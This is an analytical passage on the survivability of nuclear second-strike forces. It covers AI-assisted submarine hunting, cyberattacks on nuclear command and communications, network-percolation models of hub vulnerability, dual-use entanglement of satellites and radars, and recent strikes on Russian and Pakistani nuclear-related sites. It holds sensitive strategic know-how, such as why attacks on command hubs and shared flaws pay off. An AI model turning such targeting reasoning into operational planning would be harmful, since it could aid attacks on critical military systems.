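Underwater drones could in principle take over the work of trailing submarines, and AI would let them steer, avoid obstacles and interpret sonar without a crew. Limited endurance is one obstacle. A Chinese study put the range of a large American drone with an improved power source at about 2,780 kilometers at 9.3 kilometers per hour, or roughly 12 days of travel. China is now testing two drones about 40 meters long. Horowitz lists their range as 18,500 kilometers, which would take nearly three months at the same speed. If that figure is right, endurance is becoming less of a problem.

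Communication is harder to fix. If one drone has to hand the trail to another, a second drone must be within signaling distance wherever the submarine goes. Stefanick generously assumes a signaling distance of 10 kilometers, though signaling that far requires a noise the submarine might hear. Covering 10 million square kilometers of ocean at that spacing would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. Drones look much more useful near a port or inside a bastion than in the open ocean.

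### How defenders turn the search around

An attack submarine searching a bastion exposes itself to the defender's sensors. Stefanick models this as two simultaneous random searches. If the defender finds the intruder at rate a, and the intruder finds the missile submarine at rate b, the defender succeeds first with probability a/(a + b). Enough sensors to make a three times b would give the defender a 75 percent chance of succeeding first. Even after the intruder finds its target, the missile submarine can lead it past a known sensor.

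Decoys lengthen the search. A simple decoy plays a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. The Russian design bureau Rubin advertises a drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and travel 1,400 kilometers, though outsiders can't verify how well it works. AI could generate more varied false sounds. China and Russia also have large stocks of naval mines, which could make the approaches to a bastion dangerous.

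AI may help a navy defending its ballistic missile submarines more than it helps one hunting them. The defender can record the background noise of its own waters for years and check its software against known traffic, while a foreign submarine passing through has far less data to work with.

### Which fleets are easier to find

American missile submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean. Stefanick's six-month search would take about five years over an area ten times as large, and Russian or Chinese forces would have to conduct it far from home.

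Chinese submarines are in a much weaker position. They have to pass through straits that Japan and the United States monitor to reach the open Pacific, so they mostly stay in nearby seas. Asia Times quotes a Chinese assessment that the United States has enough attack submarines to follow every Type 094 on patrol in peacetime. But James Fanell, a retired American naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the Navy could not be sure of finding these boats once a crisis had begun. California Insider's *China Ramping Up Nuclear-Powered Submarine Production* quotes US naval intelligence testimony that China's next class, the Type 096, will be quieter and able to hit large parts of the United States from protected waters. That reach should reduce its need to pass through the straits.

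Britain's four missile submarines all leave from Faslane in Scotland through the Firth of Clyde, so an attacker knows where to wait for them. Beyond the firth they can hide anywhere in the North Atlantic, but Britain often has only one at sea. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of tracking that submarine, and able to destroy the others in port, would have a 90 percent chance of disarming Britain. If it had the same independent chance of tracking each of six Chinese submarines at sea, its chance of tracking all six would be 53 percent.

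### How long the advantage might last

The British engineer David Stupples makes the boldest forecast. He thinks AI and networks of sensors could make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s. Asia Times reports his view along with Chinese articles claiming that such a network could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 percent. It also cites two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, who point out that this would require many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on how each target sounds. China is working on such a network, called Transparent Ocean, which would use AI to combine data from sensors ranging from the seabed to space. Horowitz says it is still being researched and prototyped, and considers an AI-enabled transparent ocean unlikely because communicating under water is so difficult.

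Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 Australian study by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, forecast that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s (quoted in *Quantum sensors and vulnerable submarines*), which could be consistent with Stefanick's view.

The physical part of Stefanick's case is strong. Software cannot recover a signal that never reached the sensor, and rivals would notice anyone building an ocean-wide network in time to prepare decoys and jamming. The 20-year forecast about AI is less secure. Winter-Levy acknowledged on 80,000 Hours that AI might invent detection methods nobody has thought of. Better software for existing sonar arrays, the one improvement Sanchez considers realistic, would give no outward sign. A government could therefore fear that its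 submarines had become easier to track and have no way to check.

### Staying in touch

A hidden submarine still needs a launch order unless its commander already has authority to fire. Even very-low-frequency radio penetrates at most a few tens of meters of seawater, so a deep submarine has to trail an antenna closer to the surface, which restricts its speed and depth. It can receive messages without revealing its position, but a reply might expose it, so leaders ashore may never know whether a message arrived. An attacker that cannot find the submarines might therefore attack the transmitters instead.

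## Disabling nuclear command and communications

An attacker could target radio transmitters or other parts of a nuclear command system. In the retaliation formula, such an attack lowers c, the chance that a launch order is given and gets through. A successful attack could prevent the launch of even those weapons that the attacker had failed to find.

### What an attacker could aim at

An attacker could kill a country's leaders, or cut them off from their forces, before they can order retaliation, which is called decapitation. It could also blind the satellites and radars that give warning, which would hurt a country that plans to launch under attack more than one that plans to wait until the attack is over. It could cut or jam the links that carry orders, or leave the systems running but corrupt their data, so that leaders see a false picture or crews doubt a genuine order.

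Cyber operations, which break into an opponent's computers to spy on or disrupt them, could in principle help with all of this. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, point out that accidents, such as the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, have already produced some of the effects an attacker would want, so causing them on purpose must be at least technically possible. But the operators caught both errors, and an attacker would have to prevent that.

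None of the best-known precedents for an attack on nuclear command cut a leader off from nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel used the Stuxnet computer worm to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. Israel reportedly used cyber operations to disable Syrian air defenses during a 2007 raid, and the United States may have interfered with North Korean missiles. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, treats these cases as signs that governments are willing to try such an attack.

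### Cold War fears of decapitation

In the 1980s, several analysts argued that command was the weakest part of the American arsenal. John Steinbruner wrote in 1981 that 50 nuclear weapons would probably be enough to stop the United States from directing its forces to any coherent purpose, though individual crews might still do great damage. The country had thousands of strategic warheads at the time. Desmond Ball argued the same year that a nuclear war would be very hard to keep limited, because the command systems needed to control it were more vulnerable than the weapons. In his 1983 book on nuclear command, Paul Bracken worried that during an alert a precaution by one side could trigger precautions by the other, because each side's warning network watched the other's. Bruce Blair argued in 1985 that the usual comparisons of surviving warheads left out the weakness of the command system.

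Official studies also found US nuclear command and communications vulnerable. In 1979, a Strategic Air Command group called warning and communications systems "fragile," according to a declassified history quoted by Gartzke and Lindsay. Two years later, a Pentagon report found that the United States could not be sure its leaders would survive a surprise attack and stay connected to the nuclear forces. It listed sabotage, jamming and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion among the dangers. The United States has since added safeguards and backups, but the public summary of a 2015 audit still cited "known capability gaps or deficiencies."

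Soviet leaders had the same fear. In late 1983 the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in Europe, whose short flight time threatened Soviet command posts. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, draws on East German intelligence files to describe Project RYaN, the KGB's program through the 1980s to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB created 300 positions for it and listed 292 warning signs, some of which involved watching the White House parking lot.

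Fear of decapitation made Soviet warning less reliable without any American interference. According to the defector Oleg Gordievsky, KGB officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they didn't believe it. Their reports then alarmed Moscow, which asked for more. By August 1984, senior KGB and East German officials were discussing how to avoid being deceived by faulty indicators.

### Canopy Wing

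The Soviet fear had some basis. In the early 1980s, the United States allegedly had a secret program called Canopy Wing to disrupt Soviet command. Most public information about it comes from East German intelligence, which obtained classified documents, reportedly from a source in NATO. Those documents described jamming Soviet communications just before an attack, destroying command bunkers with precision weapons, and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines. Lindsay quotes officials from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact who said the program "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines."

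Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that the program only made sense as part of a first strike. Disabling Soviet communications for a few hours would have achieved little by itself, because the Soviet Union would have restored them and prepared to fire, expecting an attack. The repairs would also have made much of the American intelligence about the system useless. The United States would therefore have had only one chance to destroy Soviet nuclear forces while communications were down.

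Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, say the United States kept the program secret because the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. The Soviets may have fixed them in the mid-1980s, after the leak.

The leak may also have frightened Soviet leaders. At a 1993 conference, former Soviet Foreign Ministry official Sergei Tarasenko described a top-secret KGB paper from late 1983, which reported that the United States had prepared for a first strike and might begin with a surgical attack on Soviet command centers. The paper's timing fits the Pershing II deployment as well as it fits Canopy Wing. Nobody outside government knows whether Canopy Wing would have worked.

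### Centralized and dispersed networks

The damage from an attack on a command system depends heavily on how the system is connected. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, classifies networks by whether they rely on a few large hubs or many small stations, and by whether conventional forces share them. Schneider links each combination to a different danger:

| | Few large hubs, few paths | Many small stations, many paths |
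|---|---|---|
| **Shared with conventional forces** | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| **Nuclear only** | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

A deliberate strike becomes tempting when an attacker is confident that destroying a few command and communications hubs would disable the opponent's nuclear forces. Keeping nuclear and conventional networks separate adds to that confidence because the attacker knows which system it is hitting. A defender that sees the same weakness might also decide to fire first.

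Inadvertent use happens when, during a conventional war, one side attacks a hub shared by conventional and nuclear forces to weaken ordinary military operations, and the other mistakes this for the start of a nuclear attack. Accidental use is a launch that no government chose. Schneider expects it to be most likely in a shared network with many small parts, because such a network is so complicated that its operators may not know how it will behave when something fails.

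These hypotheses have not been tested in a nuclear war. Real systems also fit more than one category. The American warning system, for example, now has so many sensors that losing one matters little, but they send their data to a few large processing centers. There are even fewer command posts, which Schneider considers the hardest targets for a cyberattack and the most dangerous to lose. Governments accept that fragility to keep control, since each additional person who can order a launch might do so without permission.

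Dispersing communications to protect them is an old idea. In 1962 Paul Baran, at the research organization RAND, proposed digital networks with many possible routes, so that the stations that survived an attack could stay in touch. His work later helped inspire the internet.

Percolation theory, which studies how networks break up as their parts fail, puts numbers on the difference between a hub-based and a dispersed network. For a large network with randomly placed links, the threshold is

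f = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

Here f is the share of stations that must fail at random before the network breaks into small, disconnected pieces. The term κ is the mean of the squared number of links per station, divided by the mean number of links. Squaring gives extra weight to stations with many links, so these hubs make κ larger.

If each of 1,000 stations has four links, κ is 16/4, or 4, and two-thirds of the stations must fail before the network breaks up. If instead 950 stations have two links each and 50 hubs have 40 each, the average is still about four, but κ rises to about 21 and f, the share of stations that must fail, rises to about 95 percent. Random failures mostly hit small stations, and the remaining hubs keep the network connected.

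An attacker would aim at the hubs. Destroying all 50 would remove only 5 percent of the stations but about three-quarters of the links. The remaining stations would average about one link each, too few to keep the network connected. In the network without hubs, destroying any 50 stations would do little harm.

Schneider writes that networks with large hubs and few paths break down after fewer losses. This is true of deliberate attacks, but the formula shows that hubs can help a network withstand more random failures. A command system could therefore survive decades of ordinary breakdowns and still be easy to disable on purpose.

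The formula cannot predict how a real command system would fail. The American system is far smaller than the networks the formula describes, and engineers did not connect its parts at random. A second strike needs at least one working path from someone with authority to enough of the surviving weapons, and such a path could remain even if most stations were disconnected.

### Backup links and shared flaws

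A country with several independent communication links is very unlikely to lose all of them. Suppose it can send a launch order over five links, and an attack has a 30 percent chance of disabling each one. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.24 percent.

Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the attacker can exploit a flaw present in all five. The chance of losing every link rises to about 10 percent:

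0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0024 ≈ 0.102

When a shared flaw makes communication links fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Such a flaw disables either every link or none. Adding a sixth link with the same flaw would lower the risk of losing every link only from 10.2 to 10.1 percent, while halving the chance of the shared flaw would lower it to about 5 percent.

Many systems could share a flaw if they use the same computer chip or rely on the same satellite navigation network. Schneider thinks a hidden weakness inside the weapons themselves would create the greatest temptation to strike first. Planting one would mean infiltrating the supply chain for parts such as chips, which would take years. Lindsay recommends using different kinds of equipment, so that an attacker would need a separate flaw, and separate access, for each type. However, it is harder to make varied equipment work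 together.

The effect of an outage also depends on how long it lasts. Schneider notes that a cyberattack on a data center's power or cooling would probably have only a brief effect, because such sites should have backups. A brief outage could be disastrous for missiles in silos if warheads were already on their way, but a submarine could wait weeks for contact to be restored, as long as an authorized leader was still alive to give the order. Cutting communications briefly is therefore most useful to an attacker that can also kill the leaders or destroy the weapons before communications return.

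### What AI changes

During 2026, AI models found software flaws and weaknesses in encryption much faster than human researchers had. Most of the discoveries made public were in widely used software or published encryption methods, so they do not show that any nuclear command system has the same weaknesses. The main studies of cyberattacks on NC3, by Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), Lindsay (2019) and Schneider (spring 2026), cannot settle whether any does, because they came out before many or all of the discoveries.

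Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Lindsay says that almost every cyber operation needs custom engineering and extensive intelligence about its target, sometimes from human spies. The most sensitive military networks are usually isolated from the internet. Schneider adds that tapping a cable requires physical access to it, and interfering with a radio relay requires being within range and usually breaking its encryption. Even if an AI model could break the encryption, the attacker would still have to get within range.

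A hypothetical example shows how much the other steps matter. Suppose an attacker has a 20 percent chance of finding a usable flaw, a 30 percent chance of reaching the system, a 50 percent chance of keeping that access until a crisis, and a 50 percent chance that the attack then works. The overall chance of success is 1.5 percent. If AI made the attacker certain to find a flaw, the overall chance would rise fivefold to 7.5 percent, which is still far too low to rely on when starting a nuclear war. AI might also improve the odds at other steps, for example by helping analysts work out a network's layout from intercepted signals.

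Old NC3 hardware often runs unusual software that few outsiders have seen, which gives an AI model less to study. But Gartzke and Lindsay name antiquated infrastructure as one source of NC3's vulnerability, and the people who designed that infrastructure did not have modern attackers in mind. Replacing it with digital equipment can improve warning and authentication, but it also gives attackers more possible ways in.

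The attacker's biggest problem may be that it cannot test the attack on the real system without risking discovery. It could build a copy, but the copy would be only as accurate as the attacker's intelligence about the system. Holmes (2020) warns in *Article Review 145* that a weapon kept so secret that nobody practices with it may perform badly or not work at all. The defender can test its own system openly and use the same AI tools to search its own code. These measures help only if the defender fixes the flaws it finds, which may be slow in a system that has to run continuously.

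AI could matter most when a country with excellent intelligence attacks one with weak defenses. Gartzke and Lindsay expect the command systems of newer nuclear powers, such as North Korea, to be easier to compromise than the American system.

Corrupting data may be more practical than shutting a system down. Schneider considers it the kind of attack most likely to cause a disaster. Even small manipulations could make operators distrust all the information they receive, so an attack would not have to fool everyone. AI has made convincing fake voices easy to produce, but a familiar voice is not enough to order an American launch, which requires an encrypted message. Fake voices might do more harm by confusing leaders who are still deciding what to do. Errors in AI used within the command system might confuse them too. However, Schneider reports that people have so far been very cautious about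 nuclear alarms, especially when they suspected a cyberattack.

### Why a hidden exploit cannot deter

A cyber exploit against nuclear command, meaning a way of using a particular flaw in its systems, may help a country win a war but cannot prevent one. The exploit cannot deter an opponent that does not know about it, and an opponent that knows enough to believe the threat can usually fix the flaw. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. Stuxnet, for example, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. A country can reveal its nuclear missiles without this problem because an opponent that knows about them still cannot stop them all.

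This secrecy could make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose country A has secretly disabled country B's command system. A knows it doesn't need to back down, but can't tell B what it has done without losing the advantage. B thinks it can still retaliate, so it stands firm too, and may take risks it would never take if it knew the truth. In Schelling's model, disabling B's command system also raises h, the value A places on a successful surprise attack. A would therefore attack on less suspicion of B than before, and B can't see this change.

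If B discovers the intrusion but can't fix it, A might briefly be able to force concessions. B might also fire while it still can. If B fixes it, the previous balance returns, but B now has evidence of A's hostile intentions. A false alarm could have similar effects. B may also be unable to tell whether an intruder came to spy or to prepare an attack, since both use many of the same methods.

Gartzke and Lindsay think an intrusion into a nuclear command system is more dangerous if it goes undiscovered, because a government that learns of its weakness might choose to compromise. Many analysts worry more about a government that discovers its command system is failing and rushes to use its weapons. Gartzke and Lindsay expect the greatest risk between a strong country and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The stronger side can carry out the attack, and the weaker side may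 push a crisis to the brink of war, relying on a deterrent that no longer works. The United States and Russia are both skilled at defending their networks, so a secret attack by one on the other is less likely to succeed.

The evidence for any of this is indirect. Schneider notes that studies of past cyberattacks, surveys and wargames have found little sign that cyber operations make crises more violent. Those studies are weak evidence about the effects of an attack on nuclear command during a nuclear crisis. A wargame with 580 players also suggests that having a cyber exploit against nuclear command can make its owner overconfident.

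The secrecy problem also has exceptions. Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could replace it and if the opponent might struggle to counter it. Exploits against nuclear command have rarely looked replaceable, because each takes so much work. If AI made them much easier to produce, a government could reveal one to prove that its threat was real and keep the others hidden. Its opponent would not know how many were left, so it could no longer dismiss such a threat as a bluff, even if the government had no exploits left.

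## Attacks on satellites, radars and networks shared with conventional forces

A country can damage an opponent's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) without meaning to, because many of the satellites, radars and networks that support a second strike are dual-use, meaning they also serve conventional forces. A strike on a dual-use system that is meant only to weaken conventional operations is an incidental attack. The victim may be unable to tell it from a deliberate attack on NC3, because the damage is the same. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) argues that incidental attacks could lead to a nuclear war that neither side intended.

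### Why nuclear and conventional forces share equipment

Sharing systems between nuclear and conventional forces saves money. For example, infrared satellites built to warn of nuclear attack can also warn of conventional missiles at little extra cost, because they detect a launch whatever warhead the missile carries. The United States also cut spending on nuclear command after the Cold War and kept fewer backups (Acton, *For Better or for Worse*, 2019), which makes each remaining system more important.

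*Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017) sets out Russian and Chinese views on mixing nuclear and conventional forces. In the Russian chapter, Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov write that Russia keeps missile submarines and bombers at the same bases as other ships and aircraft for economic and administrative reasons. In the Chinese chapter, Tong Zhao and Li Bin attribute China's mixing of forces mainly to engineering and logistical convenience. China's DF-26 missile, for example, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

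Some foreign analysts suspect that China mixes its nuclear and conventional forces on purpose, so that an enemy will hesitate to attack its conventional missiles. Zhao and Li found no hard evidence of this. They add that China has since noticed the advantage and is reluctant to give it up.

| System | Nuclear role | Conventional role | Reason to attack it in a conventional war |
|---|---|---|---|
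| American infrared warning satellites | First warning of a nuclear missile attack | Alert regional missile defenses | More conventional missiles get through |
| American warning radar at Fylingdales, Britain | Tracks incoming nuclear missiles | Helps defend against conventional missiles | More conventional missiles get through |
| American AEHF communications satellites | Carry orders to nuclear forces | Carry protected messages to conventional forces | Cuts units off from their commanders |
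| Russian early-warning radars | Confirm a nuclear missile attack | Track satellites, which could help Russia attack them | Protects the attacker's satellites |
| Chinese air-defense radars | Help protect nuclear forces | Help protect conventional forces | Opens a path for aircraft |
| Chinese missile bases | Oversee nuclear missile brigades | Oversee conventional missile brigades | Reduces missile attacks on ships and airfields |

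Outsiders know much less about the Russian and Chinese systems than about the American one. Even Chinese experts disagree about whether China has a separate command network for its nuclear forces.

A sensor can also become dual-use without being modified. A boost-glide weapon is launched to high speed by a rocket and then glides to its target, too low for warning radars to detect it until late in its flight. Satellites that detect the launch are probably the best source of early warning. Acton therefore expects that if the United States deployed conventional gliders, Russian warning satellites would gain a role in conventional war and the United States would have a reason to attack them.

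### What an attacker gains

Warning time strongly affects how much territory a missile-defense battery can protect. An interceptor that averages 2 kilometers per second can travel 200 kilometers if it has 100 seconds to reach an incoming missile, and 300 kilometers if it has 150. The extra 50 seconds more than double the area within reach, because area grows with the square of distance. Destroying the satellite that provides that extra warning could leave airfields and ports undefended.

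AI can make a sensor more valuable by connecting it to more weapons. The Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control program aims to send data from any sensor to any weapon that can use it. Software would sort the data and suggest which weapon should fire. A satellite that once alerted a few missile-defense batteries might help ships, aircraft and artillery across a region, so an enemy would gain more by destroying it. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2020 that nuclear command would also run partly over this network.

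The same software could make a sensor a less valuable target if others can replace it. Destroying one of fifty radars achieves little when the network can fill the gap with data from the rest. This does not protect the large warning satellites because there are too few of them.

*NC3 and Crisis Instability* (Press, 2019) notes that almost every major American operation since 1991 has begun with air and missile strikes on air-defense radars, military communications and leaders. Similar strikes against a nuclear-armed opponent could damage its NC3 even if its nuclear and conventional networks were separate. Analysts might mistake the purpose of a building, or a conventional strike might kill a leader needed to order retaliation. Press estimates that even the United States has only a few dozen critical NC3 sites, compared with hundreds of targets associated with its missiles, submarines and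 bombers.

Russian planners have similar reasons to attack American systems. Arbatov and his co-authors describe a common Russian view that NATO's precision weapons depend on satellites, and that Russia could not ignore this weakness even in a non-nuclear war. NATO could feel equally strong pressure to attack Russian systems in a conflict in the Baltic states, where it had few troops when Acton wrote in 2019. He thought the United States would probably strike deep inside Russia, including at command and communications sites, to give reinforcements time to arrive.

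The two sides may disagree about what a radar is for. In 2016 the United States and South Korea agreed to deploy THAAD, a missile-defense system, against North Korean missiles. Chinese experts thought its radar could watch China's long-range missiles release their warheads and decoys, which would help American defenses stop the warheads. Retired Major General Yin Zhuo argued that China should consider destroying THAAD at the start of a war with the United States. Zhao and Li expect that Beijing would see such a strike as restoring its nuclear deterrent, while Washington would see it as an extreme provocation.

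### Weapons against satellites

China in 2007, the United States in 2008, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021 each used a missile to destroy one of its own satellites, but no country has yet destroyed another's. All four satellites were in low orbit, where many reconnaissance satellites fly. The American missile was a ship-based interceptor designed for missile defense, so a country can have an anti-satellite weapon without having set out to build one.

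The satellites that matter most for nuclear warning and communications are much harder to reach. Most are in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometers up, or in long elliptical orbits. A missile would need several hours to climb to geostationary orbit, so the satellite's owner might have time to detect the missile and move the satellite. Acton wrote in 2019 that Russia and China were developing weapons that could physically destroy satellites at these heights. An attacker could also jam a satellite's signals, dazzle its sensors with a laser, break into its software, or bomb the ground stations that receive its data.

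Arbatov and his co-authors think both sides would probably spare each other's warning satellites in a conventional war, because both understand the danger. But they expect attacks on communications satellites in the same orbit, and think these would very probably destroy a few warning satellites by accident. That seems too pessimistic for a weapon aimed at a single satellite, since neighbors in geostationary orbit are usually tens of kilometers apart. Debris or mistaken identification could still cause the accidental loss of a warning satellite.

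Fear of anti-satellite weapons could be dangerous even if nobody used them. Some Chinese experts told Zhao and Li that China should consider destroying American warning satellites in a war over Taiwan, so that more of its conventional missiles would get past missile defenses. But most of the Chinese experts they interviewed doubted that anti-satellite weapons would give China a decisive advantage. If Washington overestimates China's willingness to use them, it might mistake routine movements for preparations for an attack and strike first.

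Physical attacks achieve much less against large constellations of small satellites. Suppose 100 small warning satellites circle the Earth in low orbit, and an average of five can see a given battlefield at any moment. If their positions are random and an attacker destroys 50, none will be in view about 8 percent of the time. If it destroys 80, none will be in view about 37 percent of the time. Destroying 80 would take at least 80 interceptors and leave only intermittent gaps in coverage, while destroying one or two large satellites in high orbit might create a lasting gap.

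The US Space Development Agency is building constellations of small satellites, some of which track missiles. Losing a few of the tracking satellites should also cause less alarm, since the United States would still receive warning of a nuclear attack. But the satellites may share software and ground stations, so a cyberattack or a strike on the ground could disable many of them. A nuclear explosion in low orbit could do the same, and American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Constellations therefore discourage attacks on individual satellites more than attacks on the whole system.

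### Three paths to escalation

*Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, Acton's Belfer Center summary of his argument, identifies four causes of the growing danger. Non-nuclear weapons can threaten more of an opponent's NC3. Digital equipment and fewer backups have made NC3 easier to disrupt. More of it also has conventional uses. American, Russian and Chinese military doctrines seem to put more emphasis on attacking such systems. Incidental attacks are therefore becoming more likely, and each could do more harm to the victim's nuclear command.

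Acton describes three ways in which an incidental attack could lead toward nuclear use:

- **Crisis instability:** The victim fears that the attacker is trying to destroy its ability to retaliate. Russia and China are more likely to fear this than the United States.
- **Misinterpreted warning:** The victim believes the attacker is preparing to use nuclear weapons, perhaps only a few of them.
- **The damage-limitation window:** The victim does not expect an immediate nuclear attack, but fears losing its chance to limit the damage if the war turns nuclear later.

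In a hypothetical war over the Baltic states, Russia fires 40 conventional ballistic missiles at NATO airfields and ports. American satellites detect the launches, and missile defenses stop 24 of the missiles. Russian commanders calculate that without the satellites the defenses would stop only 12, so 28 missiles would get through instead of 16. They disable several of the satellites before the next attack.

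Those satellites also warn of nuclear missiles heading for the United States, and alert the interceptors in Alaska and California that might stop a small number of them. Russia would have good reason to disable the satellites before a limited nuclear strike, so the United States could mistake an attack on them in a conventional war for preparation for a nuclear one. This danger is called misinterpreted warning. Acton describes how such an attack would look to the United States in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*: "it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war."

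How alarmed American leaders should be depends on how plausible they find the conventional explanation. Suppose they had put the chance that Russia was preparing a nuclear strike at 2 percent, and thought there was a 50 percent chance that it would attack the satellites if it was. Suppose they also saw a 10 percent chance that Russia would attack them for purely conventional reasons. By Bayes' theorem, the attack should raise their estimate of a coming nuclear strike to about 9 percent:

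(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.09

If they had thought a purely conventional attack on the satellites only 1 percent likely, the same evidence would raise their estimate to about 51 percent. This example supports the point in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) that leaders who dismiss the possibility of accidental escalation make it more likely, because they are more inclined to read ambiguous events in the worst way.

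Even if American leaders correctly decide that no nuclear strike is coming, they may worry about losing the chance to limit the damage if one came later, known as the damage-limitation window. American plans for nuclear war include destroying as many enemy weapons as possible and intercepting some of the rest, which requires sensors that can find mobile launchers and guide missile defenses. If Russia seems about to disable more of those sensors, American leaders might feel that they have to act while they still can. They could threaten nuclear use unless the attacks stop, or bomb anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia.

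The window can matter even if damage limitation would fail. In a preface added after publication, Acton says he does not think the United States could take away Russia's or China's second strike. But political leaders may not know how unlikely damage limitation is to succeed, and may be unwilling to give up the option during a war.

The United States might also bomb Russian early-warning radars, because they track satellites and could help Russia attack more of them. Russia would then lose part of its warning system to a country it already suspects of planning a disarming strike, creating a risk of crisis instability. It might disperse its mobile launchers, put bombers on alert or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Any of these steps could strengthen Washington's original fear that Russia was preparing for nuclear war.

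An American attack on Russia's warning satellites would make the situation worse. Arbatov and his co-authors say Moscow might respond by starting the launch sequence for its land-based missiles. Under standard procedures, it would probably not fire the missiles until its radars confirmed an attack or an enemy destroyed the radars, and in this war the United States has already bombed some of them.

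Losing satellites also removes a check on false alarms. In 1995 Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled an American submarine-launched missile. According to Zhao and Li, many analysts believe that Russia's warning satellites helped it recognize the mistake.

Russian leaders have long feared that the United States could destroy their nuclear forces with conventional weapons, although some Russian specialists consider this unrealistic. *Entanglement* calculates that an attacker would need 14 cruise missiles to be 95 percent sure of hitting one missile silo if half the missiles landed within 5 meters of their target, and 35 if half landed within 8 meters. Attacking a field of about 90 silos would therefore take between 1,260 and 3,150 missiles. Future gliders would arrive faster, but it is unclear whether they would be accurate enough to destroy silos. Fear of such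 an attack can still affect Moscow's decisions in a war, especially if its warning system is damaged.

According to the Belfer Center brief, nuclear threats, dispersal of forces and further non-nuclear strikes are more likely responses to such attacks than nuclear use. Each could still make the other side more afraid.

### Strikes on nuclear-related targets since 2024

On May 23, 2024, a Ukrainian drone strike damaged the Armavir radar station in southern Russia. The station has two early-warning radars with a range of about 6,000 kilometers, according to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the United States. *Strike on Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is a Big Deal* (The War Zone, 2024) says the strike was apparently the first of its kind. Later that month, Ukraine also attacked a warning radar at Orsk, near Kazakhstan. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports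 that the United States officially expressed concern to Ukraine.

Ukraine may have attacked the Armavir radar because it could track ATACMS, the American-supplied ballistic missiles that Ukraine was firing at Crimea. This is plausible because Crimea is roughly 550 kilometers from Armavir, and at that distance the curve of the Earth would hide a missile only below about 18 kilometers. The explanation fits the Orsk attack poorly because that radar is more than 1,000 kilometers from Ukraine. In *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, a commentary on Ukraine's use of American weapons, Acton (2024) stressed that these were "no ordinary radars" because they formed part of Russia's strategic warning system.

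Later strikes on other Russian radars show that such attacks can have routine military motives. In October 2026 Ukraine's General Staff said it had hit a $100 million radar in Krasnodar Krai to make it harder for Russia to monitor its airspace (Rushton, 2026, *Ukrainian military strikes million-dollar Russian radar in Krasnodar Krai, General Staff claim*). In November Ukraine struck a radar in the Smolensk region that Russia had turned toward Ukraine to detect ballistic missiles, according to Militarnyi's *Russians Turned MRIK-VKO Radar Station Toward Ukraine Before DIU Strike* (2026).

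On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers at several air bases with drones it had smuggled into Russia in trucks. Russia had been using these bombers to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine, but some of them also belong to its long-range nuclear forces. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones.

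On May 10, 2025, during a four-day conflict with Pakistan, India struck Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. It also hit an air base at Sargodha, near the Kirana Hills, where some analysts suspect Pakistan stores nuclear weapons. India denied attacking the hills. Pakistani officials indicated that the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons would meet, but the defense minister then said no meeting had taken place. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

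### Does the lack of nuclear use disprove the danger?

The attacks on Armavir, Orsk, the Russian bombers and the Pakistani bases did not lead to nuclear use, so a nuclear-armed country does not automatically respond with nuclear weapons when an enemy hits something connected to its nuclear forces. But four cases are too few to show that the risk is small. Even if each attack had carried a 10 percent chance of nuclear use, all four would have ended without it 66 percent of the time. Rejecting a 10 percent risk with 95 percent confidence would take about 29 such cases, all without nuclear use.

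The attackers were also less threatening than the United States would be. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so it could not follow a strike on a radar with a nuclear attack. Russia kept other radars and most of its nuclear forces. India has nuclear weapons, but its conflict with Pakistan ended before a long campaign could wear down Pakistan's command system.

Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, reject much of the case for worrying about entanglement, which they say relies on the idea that leaders must use their nuclear weapons or lose them. Leaders under attack have many other choices, such as negotiating, retaliating with conventional weapons, sending submarines to sea or dispersing missiles. Starting a nuclear war against an opponent that can retaliate would usually be the worst choice, since it would invite the attack they feared.

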